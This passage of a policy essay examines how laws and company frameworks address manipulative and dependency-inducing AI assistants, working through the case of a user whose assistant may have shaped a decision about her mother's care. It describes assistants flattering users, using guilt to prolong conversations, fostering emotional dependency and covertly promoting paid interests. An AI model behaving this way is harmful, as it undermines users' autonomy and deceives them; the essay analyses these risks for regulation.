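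Two smaller changes could matter for assistants. First, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision under the proposal. A companion app that used guilt to keep a user talking might therefore break the law even if the user never bought anything. Second, under the proposal a serious misfortune can make a person vulnerable, which could cover grief. CFG wanted the law to go further and treat all users as vulnerable to some degree.

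The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new bans but objects that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer harm, including the value of lost time. That figure covers digital commerce in general, so it provides little information about AI assistants.

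The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, deals with chatbots more directly. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, companies whose AI companions or general chatbots are open to minors could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch, and all but the smallest companies would have to monitor those risks afterwards.

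Roeingh (2026) doubts, in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, that companies could reliably predict when attachment will turn into dependency. A companion might remember that a child was lonely, say it missed her and invite her to come back. Each message could look harmless in a test before launch, even if months of such messages led her to rely on the companion. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address model training, although training can produce the agreeable manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

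### Rules in California and China

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, relies mostly on notices and safety procedures. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue. A regulator can easily check whether a company gave a notice, but the experiments on labels give little reason to expect a notice to weaken a chatbot's influence.

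The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 dealt more with how services work. They would have barred companies from designing human-like chatbots to replace social contact or induce dependence. They would also have required companies to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave easily. An assessor can test the last requirement by trying to end a conversation, but proving that a company designed its product to replace social contact would probably require internal documents.

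### Company thresholds for manipulation

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, lists four risks that developers must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter describes harmful manipulation as strategic and aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

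Google's Frontier Safety Framework added a similar threshold in September 2025. A model reaches it if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but dropped the category in April 2025, choosing to address persuasion through usage rules and other policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but none for manipulation. Companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should obtain the version that applied when the company released the model.

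These thresholds concern what a model could do, often when someone is trying to misuse it. Mara's problem is how an assistant behaves when nobody has asked it to manipulate anyone. A model could fall far short of Google's threshold and still flatter millions of people who ask it about family arguments.

| Rule or policy | Status or version | What triggers it | Whether it might cover Mara |
|---|---|---|---|
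| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and make significant harm likely | Only with evidence of a technique and of serious harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | A practice likely to sway the average consumer | Yes, if the operator hid paid promotion |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed November 2026 | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate | Possibly, if the design manipulated her into continuing |
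| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed September 2026 | Features likely to make minors dependent | No, she is an adult |
| California's SB 243 | Signed October 2025 | Missing notices or safety procedures | Only if her assistant counts as a companion |
| Google's framework | September 2025 | A capability that could cause severe harm | No, unless the model has that capability |

### The case for acting early

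Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. They add that companies have far more power and information than their users. If they are right, a regulator can reasonably expect harm before anyone has measured it. CFG argues that regulators who wait for the average to change will act too late, on a product that has already changed. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days, while a trial of the update's effects on friendships would have taken months.

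But a plausible mechanism can be misleading. Most of the experts surveyed for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* wrongly expected an ordinary chatbot to make people's choices diverge. A regulator who had acted on that prediction would have removed something useful. Precaution also has no obvious stopping point, because withdrawing an assistant might harm someone who depends on it.

This objection is stronger against drastic measures than modest ones. A regulator could ban guilt-inducing goodbyes for two years, fund a trial in the meantime, and let the ban lapse if the trial showed no benefit. If the worry proved mistaken, the ban would have done little harm. Requiring companies to keep records and share test results is also easy to justify, because the information would help settle the question whichever side is right.

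### Restricting a tool that people think with

CFG accepts that people use AI systems because they meet real needs, including help with distress. Someone might use an assistant to organise her thoughts, remember what she has decided and rehearse hard conversations. A government that removes the assistant or limits what it can discuss interferes with how she thinks, and a defender of cognitive liberty would object to that. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the government might even be removing part of her mind.

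The KIDS Act, for example, would by default stop a chatbot from reusing what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, because memory can strengthen attachment and harmful patterns. But Roeingh points out that a chatbot without memory could also miss that a child had mentioned suicide the night before. The proposal makes an exception for safety, but a company would still have to work out which memories are necessary for it. A similar rule for adults would make Mara explain her mother's condition again every evening.

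Rules about the content of replies could be even more intrusive. A law requiring assistants to present the other side of every family quarrel would often help, but it would also put the government's idea of good reasoning into private conversations. It could also endanger someone describing an abusive partner.

The main reply is that many measures would give people more control. If an operator had to publish its system prompt, nobody would lose a tool, and Mara could better judge the assistant's advice. The objection is weakest against a ban on secret commercial instructions, because a user can't have chosen to rely on an instruction she doesn't know about, and strongest against removing a feature that adults knowingly use and value.

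Optional protections avoid the charge of paternalism but may do little if people don't turn them on. Pupils in Tennessee rarely used an optional tutor, and a tired user may never open a settings page. For adults, a reasonable compromise is to make the safer setting the default and let them change it in one step. A default still steers users, so the company should say what it has chosen and why.

### Mara's case assessed

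Little is certain about Mara beyond the outline of her three months with the assistant, because nobody has yet examined the conversations or the operator's instructions. The table applies each standard of harm to what is known.

| Standard | What is known | What is missing | What would supply it | What is justified now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | She is surer of home care | Whether she would still endorse it away from the assistant | An interview after two weeks without it | A pause before any decision she can't reverse |
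| History of the desire | Her certainty grew while she used the assistant | Whether she would object to how it grew | The conversations and system prompts, which she then reads | The operator keeps these records and gives her copies of the conversations |
| Relational autonomy | She no longer consults her friends | When and why she stopped, and whether she feels entitled to decide | Dated messages, and interviews with her and her friends | She asks a friend who may disagree |
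| Competence and authenticity | The assistant interprets and writes messages for her | Whether she can still do both, and whether her values have changed | Old letters, an unaided test and a test with planted errors | She writes the next message herself |
| Cognitive integrity | She can't see the instructions or tell which notes shaped a reply | Whether the product exploited a weakness such as guilt | Design records, and tests with the notes and prompt on and off | An auditor requests the documents |
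| Cognitive sovereignty | Some of the wording she uses is the assistant's | Whether she can tell its arguments from her own | Her account of who contributed what, checked against the conversations | She notes her own reasons before asking |
| Situational disempowerment | The assistant writes to her brother for her | Whether her beliefs about him are true and the messages fit her values | His account, and her own rereading of the messages | She asks him what he meant |

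The evidence does not yet meet any of these standards for finding that the assistant harmed Mara. The strongest reason for concern is that she has grown more certain while delegating messages and losing contact with friends. Each of these changes may have an innocent explanation, but research makes the concern reasonable. At the 8% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 70 conversations would include five or six with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. But Mara may not be typical, and one person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so the true number could be zero or 30.

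There is also no evidence yet of manipulation. An auditor would look for appeals to guilt, hidden promotion and indiscriminate praise, then judge each under the competing criteria. If the assistant had repeatedly used her guilt to keep her from visiting a care home, that would be a process harm. To establish outcome harm, the auditor would also have to compare the decision she made with the one she would probably have made otherwise.

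Most of the steps in the last column take little effort, and Mara would lose little by taking them even if the assistant had only helped her. She could also retell the quarrel from her brother's side and see whether the advice changed. If she agrees, the operator should run the tests with and without her notes and its own prompt. It should fix any excessive praise it finds. A regulator has enough evidence to request the prompts and the company's sycophancy results, particularly if other users have made similar complaints. It doesn't have enough to impose a fine under Article 5, because nobody has yet identified a prohibited technique or a significant harm.

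Two findings would considerably change this assessment. If a care company had paid the operator, and the operator had used the system prompt to instruct the assistant to promote that company, a regulator could act under existing consumer law. If instead the assistant's advice was accurate and balanced, and she stood by her messages after rereading them, an assessor should drop most of the concerns about harm, even if she remained very sure of her view.

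Mara's mother needs care before any long study could finish. Mara and her brother could visit the care home together this week, ask what a night carer would cost, and find out what their mother wants.
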